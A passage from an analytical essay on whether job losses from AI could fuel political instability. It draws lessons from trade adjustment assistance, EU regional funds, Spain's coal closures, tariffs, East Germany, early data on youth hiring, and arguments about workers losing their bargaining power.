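Few displaced workers received this help. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reports that officials approved none of 26 applications in the programme's first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, but the approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in the next two years, under President Reagan. The China shock may have eliminated 2 million jobs, yet between 2004 and 2006 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000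 a year started training. Unions called it "burial insurance". Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and it has been closed to new applicants since then.

### What retraining did for earnings

People who choose to retrain may be more ambitious than those who don't, or more desperate, so comparing the two groups can be misleading. Hyman addresses this by using differences in how lenient investigators were. Two workers from the same industry could have different chances of approval only because different investigators handled their petitions. Having an investigator whose overall approval rate was 10 percentage points higher raised a worker's chance of approval by about 6 points.

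Hyman uses this difference and the earnings records of about 300,000 displaced workers to estimate that trainees gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they studied. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from more time in work. By the tenth year, though, the two groups earned the same amount a year. The gains faded only in states where training was short, which suggests many courses taught skills that soon went out of date.

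Between 2001 and 2007, the most popular occupations to retrain for included computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator, all jobs that AI now threatens. Many people who had made men's clothing retrained as sewing-machine operators, and so stayed in an industry that was losing jobs to imports.

An earlier evaluation, published by the research company Mathematica for the Department of Labor in 2012, was much more negative, putting the programme's net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant. However, it followed people for only four years, and many trainees finished their courses during the Great Recession, when jobs were scarce. Hyman's method and longer follow-up make the positive result more convincing. But the estimated return on the programme's costs was only between zero and 9 per cent a year, and Hyman studied mainly workers from stand-alone factories who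 had earned less than $50,000. City accountants might gain more or much less from a course than those workers did.

Wage insurance may be better value for money. Leibenluft cites a study by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive that compared workers just above and just below the eligibility age of 50. Eligible workers earned about $18,000 more over four years, and the scheme brought in more revenue than it cost. Unlike retraining, wage insurance gives people a reason to take a new job quickly.

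### Votes in places that got more help

Margalit's *Costly Jobs* (2011) used petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to measure job losses from trade in more than 3,000 American counties. Between 2000 and 2004, the president lost more votes over jobs that went to foreign competition than over other job losses. He lost fewer votes over these jobs where the government had approved help for more of the affected workers.

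According to a summary on the political science site Good Authority, trade-related job losses reduced President Bush's national vote share in 2004 by only about 0.2 percentage points. Even perfect assistance could therefore have won back little more than that, though a shift of this size could still matter in a close state.

Retraining had probably not yet raised many of these workers' incomes by the November 2004 election. Someone who started a two-year course in 2003 would still have been earning less than before. If assistance did soften the reaction, voters may have been responding to the benefit payments, or to official recognition that trade had harmed them. Counties with more approvals may also have differed in other ways. Margalit tested one possibility, that officials had turned down more petitions in Democratic areas, and rejected it.

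Two other studies that Leibenluft describes support the same conclusion. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that counties with a record of successful petitions later asked for less tariff protection, while rejected petitions had no such effect. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump did slightly worse in 2016 where approval rates had been higher. In the VOTER survey, however, which followed the same Americans through the elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, people exposed to trade-related layoffs became more protectionist, but this had very little to do with how they voted. If layoffs barely changed votes in those years, there was little political effect for assistance to offset.

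### European Union money in Italy and Britain

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) did almost nothing for towns as a whole. A fund for communities hurt by the North American Free Trade Agreement received less than $45 million and took over three years to start paying out. The European Union spends far more on its poorer regions through its structural funds.

Eligibility for the most generous funding stops at a geographic boundary, so researchers can compare places just inside it with places just outside. This regression discontinuity design assumes that neighbouring towns would have voted alike if both had received the same money.

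*Populist voting and losers' discontent* (Albanese, Barone and de Blasio, 2022) made this comparison for Italian municipalities in the 2013 election. More EU money lowered the populist vote by about 9 per cent of its average. If that average were 30 per cent, the funds would have reduced it to a little over 27.

The researchers' column for VoxEU, based on an earlier version, adds that money for investment and money for consumption had the same effect. This suggests that people responded to receiving help and not only to new jobs. But turnout also fell, by 9 percentage points, so some potential populist voters may have stayed at home, which is a weaker success than winning them back. The line could also separate regions with different governments, so better local services might explain part of the gap.

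Crescenzi, Di Cataldo and Giua (2020) compared Brexit referendum results on either side of an EU funding border in Wales and south-west England. The money alone made no difference to support for the EU. The Leave vote was lower only where funding had come with a real improvement in the local job market. *Money can’t buy love for Europe but success certainly can* (2019), their summary of the research, attributes this to the new economic opportunities. People may notice local job prospects more than the grants themselves.

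This second finding is less secure than the first. Funding depended on which side of the border a place was on, but nothing similar determined where jobs improved. Places with a recovering economy may have been less hostile to the EU whatever caused the recovery.

The British and Italian results also measure different things. An Italian who felt better off could reward any mainstream party, whereas a British voter had to credit the EU in particular. Lang and Lattmann found that regional aid reduced political discontent only among people with high incomes, senior jobs and a good education, who were already the least discontented. Displaced graduates in the imagined country might therefore respond better to aid than factory workers did, although a manager who has lost her job no longer has the income or position associated with this effect.

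### Closing Spain's coal mines

Spain's coal closures are a test of aid planned before the jobs disappeared. In October 2018 the Socialist government signed an agreement with unions and employers to close 28 coal mines in Asturias, León and Teruel by the end of 2019. About 1,700 miners and subcontractors stood to lose their jobs.

Miners over 48, or with 25 years' service, could retire early. Younger ones were promised €10,000, 35 days' pay for each year they had worked, and retraining for jobs in green industries. The affected municipalities would also get money for new businesses and for restoring the land. The government committed €250 million in support and investment up to 2027.

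Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino used a difference-in-differences design to compare voting in the April 2019 election in 108 coal-mining municipalities and 416 others in the same three provinces. The Socialists gained votes almost everywhere, but their share rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining areas. The gap in the party's share between the two groups had been stable since 2008, so the mining areas were probably not already moving towards the party.

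The Socialists gained votes even though their government was closing the main local industry. The gain was no larger where miners made up more of the population, so miners' gratitude for their pensions cannot be the whole explanation. It was larger in Asturias, where more miners belonged to unions. Union leaders had helped to write the deal, held local meetings to explain it and endorsed the Socialists shortly before the election. Bolet and co-authors think the unions persuaded the wider community, although Asturias also differs from the other two provinces in ways besides union membership.

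Voters were also judging promises, because the election came before the mines closed and most of the money arrived. The study cannot show whether the miners found new jobs or whether the goodwill lasted. The mines had little future in any case, since EU rules required Spain to stop subsidising uncompetitive mines after 2018. People may therefore have compared the agreement with closure on worse terms rather than with keeping their jobs.

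The scale was also tiny. The Spanish package cost about €149,000 for each job lost, including the money for communities. At that rate, a package for the imagined country's 1.5 million displaced workers would cost about €224 billion.

### Tariffs that won votes without adding jobs

In 2018 and 2019 the Trump administration raised the average American tariff on Chinese goods from 3 to 21 per cent, partly to bring back factory jobs. China retaliated with tariffs, mainly on farm products, and the American government paid farmers more than $23 billion in compensation.

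*Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026) compared local labour markets by how much the tariffs protected their industries. By 2023, employment and earnings had risen no more in protected areas than elsewhere. Companies' revenue had risen, but largely because they had raised prices, and they had spent more on machinery than on extra workers.

Exposure to the tariffs nevertheless raised Trump's share of the two-party vote by an average of about 0.8 points in the 2020 and 2024 elections. An earlier version of the paper, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2024), had already found the same contrast between jobs and votes before the 2024 election. In places that the China shock hit hard, tariffs and farm subsidies together raised his share by an estimated 1.1 points, compared with 0.5 points elsewhere. Autor and colleagues calculate that without this effect he would have lost Michigan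 and Wisconsin in 2024 but still narrowly won the presidency.

Voters seem to have understood the tariffs' economic effects. People in protected areas were no more likely to report that their income had risen. In a 2019 poll, 80 per cent of Republican voters supported the tariffs, although 60 per cent agreed that American consumers paid for them. Autor and colleagues conclude that these voters may have valued a president who confronted China on their behalf.

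The finding about votes is less firm than the finding about jobs. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and some of these areas might have kept moving towards the Republicans anyway, despite controls for earlier trends. Other researchers found that the party lost seats in the 2018 midterms because of China's retaliation.

TAA was nearly invisible compared with the tariffs. A worker had to know it existed, wait for a ruling and then study for two years before seeing a benefit. The tariffs were hard to miss and were aimed at a clear opponent. The Spanish agreement was also highly visible, because regional newspapers covered it heavily and unions explained it in person. This suggests that people reward a government they can see taking their side, sometimes even when it hasn't helped them yet or never does.

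The British referendum suggests that this does not always hold, because EU money won votes only where the job market had improved. The results may differ because Trump constantly claimed credit for his tariffs, while few British politicians wanted to praise the EU. If so, a government could spend heavily on workers displaced by AI and still lose votes to an opponent who only promised to punish the AI companies.

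### East Germany after 1990

East Germany is the hardest case for the view that money can prevent political instability. After reunification in 1990, East German factories were about a third as productive as western ones, and a government agency, the Treuhand, sold or closed them. Charles London's essay *Societal consequences of AI-induced labour-demand shocks* (2026) collects figures from several studies. The share of working-age people in the East who had a job fell from 83 per cent in 1990 to 65 per cent in 1999. By 2004 the region had received more than €1.2 trillion, about half of it in pensions, unemployment benefits and other social payments.

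The transfers greatly improved life in the East. The typical eastern household's disposable income settled at about 85 per cent of the western average, and death rates fell sharply. Even so, the Party of Democratic Socialism, a left-wing populist party, rose from 11 to 20 per cent of the eastern vote in the early 1990s. In the European elections of 2024, the radical-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) came first in the East, with almost 30 per cent of the vote, but fourth in the West.

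Poverty is unlikely to explain the AfD's success, because living standards had risen for decades by then. London argues that transfers replaced people's income but not the status and purpose they had got from work. Research by Kim Leonie Kellermann partly supports this. East Germans who had lost their jobs were less trusting, less interested in politics and less attached to mainstream parties, in some cases 30 years later. However, many AfD voters were too young to have lost a job they held under communism, since people who were 18 in 1990 were 52 by 2024.

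How the jobs disappeared may also have mattered. Anselm Hager and co-authors link the early rise of the Party of Democratic Socialism to privatisation, which many easterners saw as a sale of their factories to the West. Union representatives negotiated for Spanish miners, but most East German workers had little say over what the Treuhand did. This fits the idea that people resent decisions made without them, but the two cases differ in almost every other way, so they can't prove it.

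Timing makes any single explanation doubtful. The AfD was founded only in 2013, when unemployment in the East had been falling for years, and it grew mainly by opposing immigration. Job loss may have weakened people's ties to the older parties and left them open to a new one. Forty years of dictatorship, the departure of many young people for the West and shorter-lived attachments to western parties could also have left them open to it. It is also impossible to observe how East Germany would have fared without the transfers. Its democracy has survived with them, and its politics might otherwise have been far worse.

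### Adjustment assistance for AI

Anthropic included "automation adjustment assistance" among its policy ideas in October 2025. Leibenluft notes that officials, academics and AI companies have all cited TAA as a model, often with little thought about which parts of it worked. A straightforward copy would lack much of what has been tested:

| Feature | Apparent benefit | Did TAA have it? |
|---|---|---|
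| Longer training | Earnings gains that lasted | Yes, but many courses were short |
| Wage insurance | Higher earnings at no net public cost | Only from age 50 |
| Money for whole communities | Fewer populist votes in Italy | Hardly any |
| Terms agreed with unions | More votes for Spain's government | No |

Deciding who qualifies for aid would be harder with AI than it was with trade. Investigators could check whether a factory's customers had switched to imports. But if a bank buys AI software, stops replacing staff who leave and then cuts jobs in a bad year, investigators may be unable to tell which jobs were lost to AI. Employers would also have more reason to blame AI for unrelated cuts if their staff got extra benefits as a result.

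The Century Foundation, an American think tank, has proposed extending TAA to automation by having the Department of Labor keep a list of affected occupations. Officials would combine the list with information about each layoff. That might be quicker than investigating every company, but the list would need constant updating if AI spread fast.

Leibenluft would rather give all displaced workers much better support, with extra help for those who face unusual difficulties. He argues that it would be perverse to treat a well-paid professional replaced by AI more generously than a low-paid worker who lost a job for some other reason. A universal scheme would also pay out faster because workers would not have to prove why they lost their jobs. Its political weakness is that voters might not connect it with AI.

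Money may not be the main constraint on retraining. At TAA's median rates, two years of courses and benefits for all 1.5 million displaced workers in the imagined country would cost about $68 billion. But those workers would also need new jobs to move into. In areas of high unemployment, TAA made workers about 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to another local labour market. Those moves helped because other industries and cities were hiring, and many of the jobs were in offices.

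## How job loss from AI would differ from earlier shocks

In most earlier shocks, people who lost their jobs could look for work in an industry or a city that was still hiring. AI may leave fewer such industries and cities. It also differs from threshing machines, Chinese imports and industrial robots in how fast it could spread, whose work it does, where those people live and how much power they would have to resist.

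| | Threshing machines | China shock | Industrial robots | AI | Effect on the risk of instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and speed | Up to half of labourers' winter income, over about 20 years | About 2 million US jobs in 12 years | About 400,000 US jobs in 17 years | No clear overall loss yet, but 5% of jobs in 3 years in the imagined country | Much higher if losses come that fast |
| Who loses | Farm labourers, mostly without a vote | Factory workers, few with degrees | Factory workers, few with degrees | Young office workers first, many with degrees | Slightly higher |
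| Where | Grain-growing villages | Factory towns | Mainly car-making areas | Offices in nearly every city | Lower for local unrest, unclear for national politics |
| Exit | Mills and workshops, for those nearby | Other industries and cities | Other industries and cities | Fewer jobs that use the same skills | Higher |
| Leverage | Arson and machine breaking | Votes and some strikes | Votes and some strikes | Votes, but weaker strikes | Lower for strikes, higher for democracy in the long run |

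### Little sign of mass job loss so far

Data up to late 2026 show no fall in total employment that researchers can clearly attribute to AI, but they suggest employers are hiring fewer young people for some kinds of office work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month using records from the payroll company ADP. From November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026, employment in this sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

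Between 2022 and 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

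Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the 2025 version of the study misread young workers' troubles. One rival explanation is that higher interest rates ended a hiring boom at technology companies. But the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the study excludes those companies. Interest rates also would not explain why the gap appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and much less where they use it as a helper. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

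The pattern in France looks similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) puts the drop since November 2022 at 28.3 per cent for people aged 21 to 29 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. But fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between companies that used AI intensively and other companies.

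Canada does not fit the pattern. In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little sign that AI was responsible for weaker youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, an earlier study by Mehdi and Frenette for the same agency, found that employment generally increased up to December 2025, both in jobs where AI could do much of the work and in jobs where it could not. Mehdi and Frenette could not separate the influence of AI from the aftermath of the pandemic, population change and trade tensions with the United States.

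If AI is behind the American and French figures, the shock is unusual because hardly anyone has lost a job. A graduate who can't get hired has no former colleagues to organise with, no severance pay to claim and no employer to strike against. She may be bitterly disappointed not to have the career she expected, but the Chinese strikes suggest that people protest more readily when they have a claim to pursue.

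### Forecasts for the next few years

Goldman Sachs predicts a "slightly softer low-hire, low-fire form of full employment" in 2027, with AI displacing more people in later years (reported by Cameron). In an early 2026 survey of about 7,000 French companies, companies expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years (Genre and Parpais).

Goldman's economists add that the full effect might not appear until a recession. In past recessions employers cut routine jobs sharply, especially after a productivity boom, and never restored them. AI could therefore spread gradually and still cause sudden job losses. A company might stop replacing staff who leave for a few years, then close a department in its first bad quarter. Output would also be falling, so the politics would resemble those of an ordinary slump more than those of Hall's jobless prosperity.

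The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveys 69 economists, who put a 14 per cent chance on a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. In that scenario they expect unemployment of only 6 per cent, but that rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. They also expect the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 59.1 per cent in 2030 and 55 per cent in 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the decline.

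If AI caused half of the fall in participation by 2030 and all of the rise in unemployment from just over 4 per cent, it would have removed between 4 and 5 per cent of American jobs. This is a rough estimate and not the Institute's own. The share is nearly as large as in the imagined country, though the losses would be spread over five years instead of three.

The Stimson Center's *AI and Jobs* (2025) quotes a far more severe forecast from Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. At those rates, the imagined country would have 3.2 to 6.3 million unemployed, compared with about 2.25 million in the case defined earlier. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* points out that the economists forecast nothing like this.

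Neither side is clearly right. Amodei made his forecast in May 2025, and Goldman still saw full employment eighteen months later, so the early part of his range has not come true. Running an AI company also gives no special insight into how quickly banks and law firms reorganise. Some of the economists noted that electricity, cars and computers took decades to raise productivity even after they were widely used, but AI need not follow the same timetable. Their survey closed in February 2026, so the 14 per cent figure does not reflect what AI systems have done since. The economists also disagreed more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable it would become, and more technical progress won't settle the economic question.

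AI could differ most from earlier shocks in how fast it removes jobs. The China shock removed roughly 1.5 per cent of American jobs in 12 years, or about an eighth of a percentage point a year. The imagined country loses 1.7 per cent of its jobs a year, some 13 times as fast. By Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's estimate for 1990 to 2007, robots removed fewer jobs than Chinese imports did, and over a longer period. No study of voting in factory towns covers job losses at anything like the imagined pace, so multiplying the old effects by 13 would be a guess.

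### Are displaced professionals more dangerous?

Earlier machines mostly displaced people with little schooling, but AI may not. A 2023 Pew Research Center study, which the Stimson Center cites, found that 27 per cent of American workers with a bachelor's degree were in the jobs most exposed to AI, compared with 12 per cent of those who had only finished high school. Exposure may be a poor guide to job loss, though, because complicated jobs combine many tasks and are hard to automate completely. Hall's essay in Free Systems mentions that simpler jobs might go first, even if AI is worse at the tasks they involve.

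Peter Turchin, a biologist by training who builds mathematical models of history, thinks a surplus of would-be elites is one of the main causes of revolution. Small Wars Journal's *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (2025) applies the theory to AI. In outline:

1. Living standards stagnate for most people, and they lose trust in the government.
2. Far more people want positions of wealth and influence than there are positions to fill. AI makes this worse by doing the work of lawyers, analysts and programmers.
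3. Some of the disappointed turn against the system. Unlike the poor, they have money, skills and contacts inside the government, the army and business.
4. They lead a popular movement that a divided elite can neither satisfy nor suppress.

Turchin builds on the sociologist Jack Goldstone, who expressed the idea as a product:

**political stress = popular hardship × competition among elites × the state's financial trouble**

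Suppose each term starts at 1, and AI raises competition among elites by half and popular hardship by a tenth. Multiplying the terms gives a stress level of 1.65. If the government taxes the gains from the boom and so halves its financial trouble, stress falls to about 0.83, lower than before AI. So even on this theory, surplus professionals need not endanger a state with healthy finances.

The *Small Wars Journal* essay reports that about three-quarters of past societies in this predicament suffered a civil war, revolution or similar collapse. That share can't be read as the probability that a country with too many graduates will collapse, because historians identify such predicaments long afterwards, when they know the outcome, and can easily miss quiet periods with the same symptoms. The disappointed nobles in the older cases also often had land and armed followers, which unemployed professionals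 today do not. Nearly half of young adults in rich countries now have a degree, and many have long worked in jobs that don't need one, but those states have not broken down. Turchin did predict in 2010 that American instability would peak around 2020, but it is hard to judge a theory by one success, and the people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 were not obviously displaced. Robert Pape and Keven Ruby found that 40 per cent of the first 193 people charged were business owners or had white-collar jobs, and only 9 per cent were unemployed.

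Filipe Campante and Davin Chor argue that schooling teaches people to write, argue and organise, which they can do for an employer or for a cause. When employers pay less for those skills, educated people give up less by using them in politics. In *Why Was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* (2012), they point out that average schooling in Egypt and Tunisia more than doubled between 1980 and 2010 while good jobs for educated people remained scarce. They also tested the idea more directly with surveys from many countries, and found that people who earned less than expected for their education were more likely to take part in demonstrations and similar protests.

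This plausibly explains who protests, but it is a poor guide to whether governments fall. Activists' low earnings may also be a result of their activism rather than a cause. Several Gulf monarchies also had many educated people without suitable work, and they survived 2011, partly by spending oil money on their citizens. The protesters that year were not mainly jobless graduates either. Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian fruit seller whose death set off the protests, had not finished secondary school, and Mark Beissinger, Amaney Jamal and Kevin Mazur found that Egypt's protesters were disproportionately middle-class and middle-aged.

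Egyptians and Tunisians also could not vote their rulers out. Campante and Chor's reasoning implies that in a democracy many displaced professionals would instead join campaigns and parties, which may matter more than any riot. Spain had mass unemployment after 2008 but no radical-right party able to use it. New parties often lack people who can draft a programme, run a campaign and raise money, and displaced lawyers, marketers and programmers can do all of that. They could join the right as well as the left. Nazi students won control of Germany's national student union in 1931, when graduates faced dismal prospects and the party was still out of power.

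### Losses in nearly every city

Farm labourers in 1830 lived among others who had lost the same work, and the China shock hit towns that had specialised in furniture or clothing. Exposure to AI varies much less from place to place. Mark Muro and colleagues at the Brookings Institution estimated in 2025 that AI could change at least half the tasks of about 43 per cent of workers in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, and about 31 per cent in Las Vegas. These cities are near opposite ends of the range, but the gap between them is only about a third of their average exposure. For Chinese imports, the gap between congressional districts at the 75th and 25th percentiles was about 70 per cent of average exposure, even though that comparison excludes the most and least exposed districts.

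Actual use of AI is more concentrated. Hall notes that five states account for about half of American use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but have 38 per cent of the working-age population. But heavy use is weak evidence of coming job losses, because the people who use AI a lot may be the ones it makes more productive.

Even if job losses were spread evenly across a country, many displaced people could still live near each other. If a city with 2 million jobs lost 7 per cent of them, 140,000 people would be out of work within commuting distance of each other. If one in 200 came to a demonstration, 700 people would be there, more than enough to start a riot. Governments are also most vulnerable in cities. Jeremy Wallace found that authoritarian regimes tended not to last as long in countries where one large city dominated.

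Displaced office workers would lack a common employer and trade, as Voth argues. That would make it harder for them to organise, but not impossible. In 2023 some 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. But they had a strong union, a handful of large employers and a base in two cities. Few accountants or customer-service staff have these advantages, so scattered job losses probably lower the risk of strikes and local unrest.

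The effect on national politics could be small or large. City seats are often safe for the left, so anger there might change few results. It could still replace moderate politicians with more radical ones from the same party, as import competition did in some American districts. But if every constituency shifts by a similar amount, the shift could have a large effect on a close national election, even though it would not show up in comparisons between cities.

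### Where displaced office workers could go

In 1830, parishes with a recorded threshing machine had more riots than parishes without one, but the difference was much smaller near manufacturing towns, where mills had jobs for workers the farms didn't need. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI would have a similar alternative only in work that AI does badly.

In an ordinary labour market, displaced workers would have plenty of openings. American employers hire the equivalent of about 3 per cent of the workforce each month. At that rate, employers in the imagined country would make over 32 million hires in three years, and the 1.5 million displaced workers would need fewer than one in 20 of them. But if AI or caution led employers to cut hiring by a tenth, they would make 3.2 million fewer hires, more than twice the number of people displaced. Displaced workers would then find it harder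 to get new jobs even if most other workers' jobs were secure, as in a "low-hire, low-fire" economy.

Displaced workers also need openings that suit them. When imports closed a clothing factory, its workers could retrain as office clerks because trade had not affected office work. A displaced accountant might try auditing, payroll or financial analysis, but AI threatens these jobs for the same reason it threatens accounting. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell for young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach, and grew for experienced workers in occupations that depend more on practice and judgement. An accountant with twenty years of clients may be able to move into work that depends on judgement, but a new graduate can't, and fewer employers are offering the junior posts where people acquire it.

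Some people could move into care work, teaching or skilled trades. The Stimson Center quotes Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, saying that America already has a "massive shortage" of trade workers, and data centres need people to build and maintain them. Those moves take time, and many would mean lower pay. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that experienced Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the early 1980s still earned about 25 per cent less than expected five or more years later. A former analyst who now drives a delivery van is not counted as unemployed, but she may feel that she has lost status.

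How well people cope depends heavily on which office workers lose their jobs. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre (2026), who looked at workers' savings, age, transferable skills and local job markets as well as their exposure to AI. About 37 million Americans worked in the most exposed quarter of occupations, and roughly 70 per cent of them had an above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, about 4 per cent of the workforce, combined high exposure with little capacity to adapt. Most were women in clerical and administrative jobs, often in smaller cities such as state capitals and college towns. The same number of job losses would therefore leave secretaries with a much poorer chance of adapting than lawyers.

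Governments can also provide alternatives to unemployment. Spain let its older miners retire early, and China hires some surplus graduates into state jobs. Some of the livelier people in Marienthal emigrated, but emigration would help less if AI reached other rich countries at around the same time.

Professionals have more savings than farm labourers had, so they should be able to go longer without a wage. But many also have large mortgages. If enough of them stopped paying, banks would make losses, and the country could face a financial crisis as well as a labour-market shock. This would be a political danger, because far-right parties have gained most after financial crises, and counting displaced workers would not capture it. Nobody has estimated how likely such a crisis is.

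### Workers whom nobody needs

The hardest argument to test is that AI would eventually take away people's power to bargain at all. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors make it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), as do Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Put together, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Governments and employers share wealth and power partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army and police.
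2. AI could come to do most of this work, and the state could live on taxes from a few AI companies.
3. Workers whom AI can replace cannot win concessions by striking.
4. Automated surveillance and policing make repression cheaper, and machines do not refuse orders.
5. Those in power would then have much less reason to share the gains or, in time, to respect people's rights.

The third premise follows from simple arithmetic. A strike can work if:

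**value of the work that stops each day × days the strikers can hold out > cost of their demands**

Strikes put less pressure on employers when AI can do much of the strikers' work. Suppose a bank's accounts staff produce £10 million of value a day, want concessions that would cost £100 million and can afford to strike for 30 days. A full stoppage would cost the bank £100 million in ten days, so it should settle. If AI keeps nine-tenths of the work going, a 30-day strike would cost only £30 million, so the bank can wait. The film writers won because studios still needed them. American dockworkers were also still needed, and they won a 62 per cent pay rise over six years after a three-day strike in October 2024, then kept limits on automation in their contract.

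Some evidence also supports the fourth premise. Martin Beraja and co-authors found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that later unrest was lower where they had done so. Regimes have often fallen because soldiers or police would not defend them. David Hume argued in 1741 that rulers have only opinion to support them, since even a tyrant needs guards who are willing to obey, but his argument would hold less well if the guards were machines.

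The first premise is the part of the argument most open to doubt. Drago and Laine compare AI with oil, which gives some governments revenue that lets them ignore their citizens. Economists and political scientists disagree about how general this effect is. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to make countries less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If AI works like oil, it may do the most harm where institutions are already weak.

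People can also still vote when the economy no longer needs their work. Pensioners can't strike, yet they have secured generous support in most rich democracies because they are numerous and turn out to vote. Pessimists reply that voting protects people only while governments hold fair elections and obey the result, and they think people who have lost their economic power would find it harder to stop a government that cheated. Kulveit and co-authors add that money buys political and cultural influence, so a loss of economic power may weaken voters well before anyone cancels an election.

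Owners also depend on other people's consent for longer than the argument tends to assume. They need courts to enforce their property rights, customers with money to spend, and engineers, builders and electricity workers to keep the machines running. They also need sites for the machines, and American towns have already refused data centres. In the imagined country 95 per cent of jobs remain, so although the displaced have lost their leverage, those still working could stop nearly everything with a general strike.

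If workers had less leverage, there might well be less unrest. Unrest has been most likely where people could gain something from it, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's model an elite that faces no threat makes no concessions. A country could therefore be calm because its people had stopped expecting anything, as most families in Marienthal had. Before then, though, strikes might become more common, because workers who could see their bargaining power fading would have a reason to use it while they still had it.
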